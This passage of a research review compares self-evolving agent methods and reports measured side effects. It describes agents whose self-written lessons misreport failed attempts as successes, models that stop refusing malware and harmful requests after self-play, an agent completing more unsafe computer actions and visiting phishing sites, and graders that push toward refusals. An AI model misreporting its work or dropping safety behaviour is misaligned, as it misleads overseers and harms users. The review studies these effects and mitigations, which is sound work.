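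Wang, Lu and colleagues follow one original task, the ATM-fee task, in detail, but the agent had already passed it once in its first eight attempts. The agent's success rate across all the original banking tasks stayed near 50% during training. This does not suggest that many became newly solvable, although losses on some tasks could have hidden gains on others.

Their test set could provide a better answer. They split the 97 banking tasks into training and test sets balanced by difficulty, and one difficulty category contained tasks that 27-billion-parameter models had never solved in 24 earlier test runs. They report only overall pass rates for SENTINEL and GRPO. Separate results for the never-solved category would show, without any new training, whether SENTINEL's six extra successes in 120 attempts included any of those tasks.

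### Repairing a failure without learning from it

An agent that learns to complete a task it used to fail may have learned only how to do that task. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured success on previously failed tasks separately from success on new tasks. Their agents used ten language models. After failures, a method wrote lessons into a memory, a document of skills or a harness (the guidance and procedures around the model). The models' weights never changed, so the study bears only indirectly on reinforcement learning, which does change them.

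For each model, Zhao and colleagues collected tasks that the model had failed in all three preliminary attempts. The tasks included household chores in ALFWorld, customer service, browsing in WebArena and shopping in WebShop. The agent worked through its list in order, learned only from failed rollouts and never saw a grade or a correct answer. After an update, it made one more attempt at the tasks that had led to the new lesson. Periodically, it also attempted a fixed set of unseen tasks.

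On the four WebArena sites, agents succeeded on between 3.5% and 15.4% of their retries of failed tasks. Some of these successes may be luck, because an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task still fails four times in a row 66% of the time.

Success on unseen tasks rarely improved and sometimes fell. On WebArena's copy of the Reddit forum, one small model went from completing seven of 27 unseen tasks to completing two. A larger model repaired 11.1% of its failures but went from completing 15 unseen tasks to 13. On WebShop, Qwen3.5-27B's average score rose from 21.6% to 32.2% with the method that writes a skill document, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 31.1% to 23.8% with a harness. Extending the ALFWorld list to 800 failed tasks did not produce sustained gains.

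Some lessons were wrong. In one chore, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. The memory saved from this attempt described the search as successful and included advice for future agents to finish checking one type of container before trying another. Of the updates that human reviewers read, 25% to 53% gave the wrong cause for the failure, depending on the model, method and environment.

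When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that people had verified, the agents repaired slightly more failures, but in four of five set-ups they still did no better on unseen tasks than agents with no lessons. Lessons from successful rollouts helped more with unseen tasks than lessons from failures, even when the agent could see the verifier's feedback on its failures. However, the successful rollouts came from tasks the model had completed in all three preliminary attempts, so the two kinds of lesson also came from tasks of different difficulty.

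SENTINEL, a failure-driven curriculum, instead turns its diagnosis into a new task, and the agent learns from its own attempts at that task. A wrong diagnosis may therefore waste a task without teaching the agent a false rule. The study still shows why success on previously failed training tasks is weak evidence of a broader ability, and why a test should include hard tasks that neither agent trained on.

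### Skills that drop out of training

Moving rollouts to new tasks leaves fewer for old ones. An all-pass group gives GRPO no learning signal, but it does confirm that the agent can still do the task. SENTINEL stops drawing a generated task once the agent has mastered it, so it would not detect if the agent later forgot that task. The original tasks remain in the pool, and SENTINEL has a trigger for those that the agent seems to have forgotten. The absolute learning progress measure that Pappalardo and colleagues use also guards against forgetting, because it rises when success on a goal falls, which sends the agent back to practise that goal.

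The benefits of new tasks can outweigh forgetting. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports substantial gains from continual training on tasks written by GPT-5, both within and across environments. These gains are in overall performance, so some individual skills could still have declined.

A curriculum can also leave out skills that are hard to verify. Because SENTINEL's banking grader checks only the database, Kimi K3 writes no tasks that depend only on explaining a rule or passing a customer to a human colleague. Exploration tasks in banking must also end with a change to the bank's records.

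A grader that checks the database can also train the agent to refuse requests, because it can detect a forbidden change. Of the 932 banking tasks that Kimi K3 wrote before training, 580 required the agent to refuse something. Training neglects skills that don't affect what the database contains. The banking test uses the same kind of grader, so it could not detect a decline in those skills either.

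### Safety after self-generated training

Researchers have measured safety behaviour more directly than any other side effect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after training with Absolute Zero, a self-play method in which one model writes coding tasks and solves them. They used HarmBench and SALAD-Bench to measure how often the models responded safely to harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen to measure how often the models refused to write malware.

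| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Every score fell, and the SALAD-Bench declines are too large to be sampling noise because each of those scores comes from more than 21,000 requests. Meanwhile, the models became more capable. For example, the 7B coding model's accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%.

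Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern in SEAgent, which learns to use desktop software from a generated curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks. Its success rate on tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. On 140 risky computer tasks, it completed the unsafe action 55.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. Some of that increase may reflect greater competence, since an agent that completes more tasks will also complete more harmful ones. But the agent also stopped refusing harmful instructions that it had refused before training, and it no longer avoided phishing websites.

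The tasks themselves do not seem to have caused the decline in safety. Shao and colleagues inspected the problems and solutions from Absolute Zero and found no harmful content. They also trained the original 7B coding model to imitate the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench score fell to 52.25%, lower than the 63.5% after self-play, so the decline is not specific to reinforcement learning. They cite earlier evidence that training on harmless data can weaken safety behaviour.

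It is also unclear whether self-generated tasks are worse in this respect than coding tasks written by people, because the ablation does not include equal training on the latter. The fixed-set test could answer this if researchers added harmful requests and previously mastered tasks, and tested the model on them before and after each kind of training.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, also observed a decline in refusals among three small models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They trained each model for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, which uses GRPO on self-generated reasoning problems. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps.

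Later safety training restored some of the lost safety in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Training on 1,000 pairs of responses that favoured safe behaviour raised the 7B general model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%. Liu, Fu and Ho try to prevent the loss instead. They identify the less than 2% of internal features that most influence refusals and add a penalty for changing them during training. They report that this preserves refusals better than adding a safety reward, with little loss of capability.

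*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents can become less safe after collecting experience only from harmless tasks, even when their weights stay fixed. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had learned from experience failed safety checks in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 for unchanged agents. The benchmark uses stress tests to find cases where learning leads to unsafe behaviour, so the difference does not show how often this happens in normal use.

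Learning from experience can also improve safety when safety is one of its aims. *SafeEvolve* (2026) changes both the model and its harness, and reduced the success of attacks hidden in material that an agent reads while using tools. In the same comparison, GRPO improved some safety measures but made the agent much less useful with tools. Training can therefore improve safety at the expense of usefulness, or the reverse, and a test of task success alone would miss a decline in safety.
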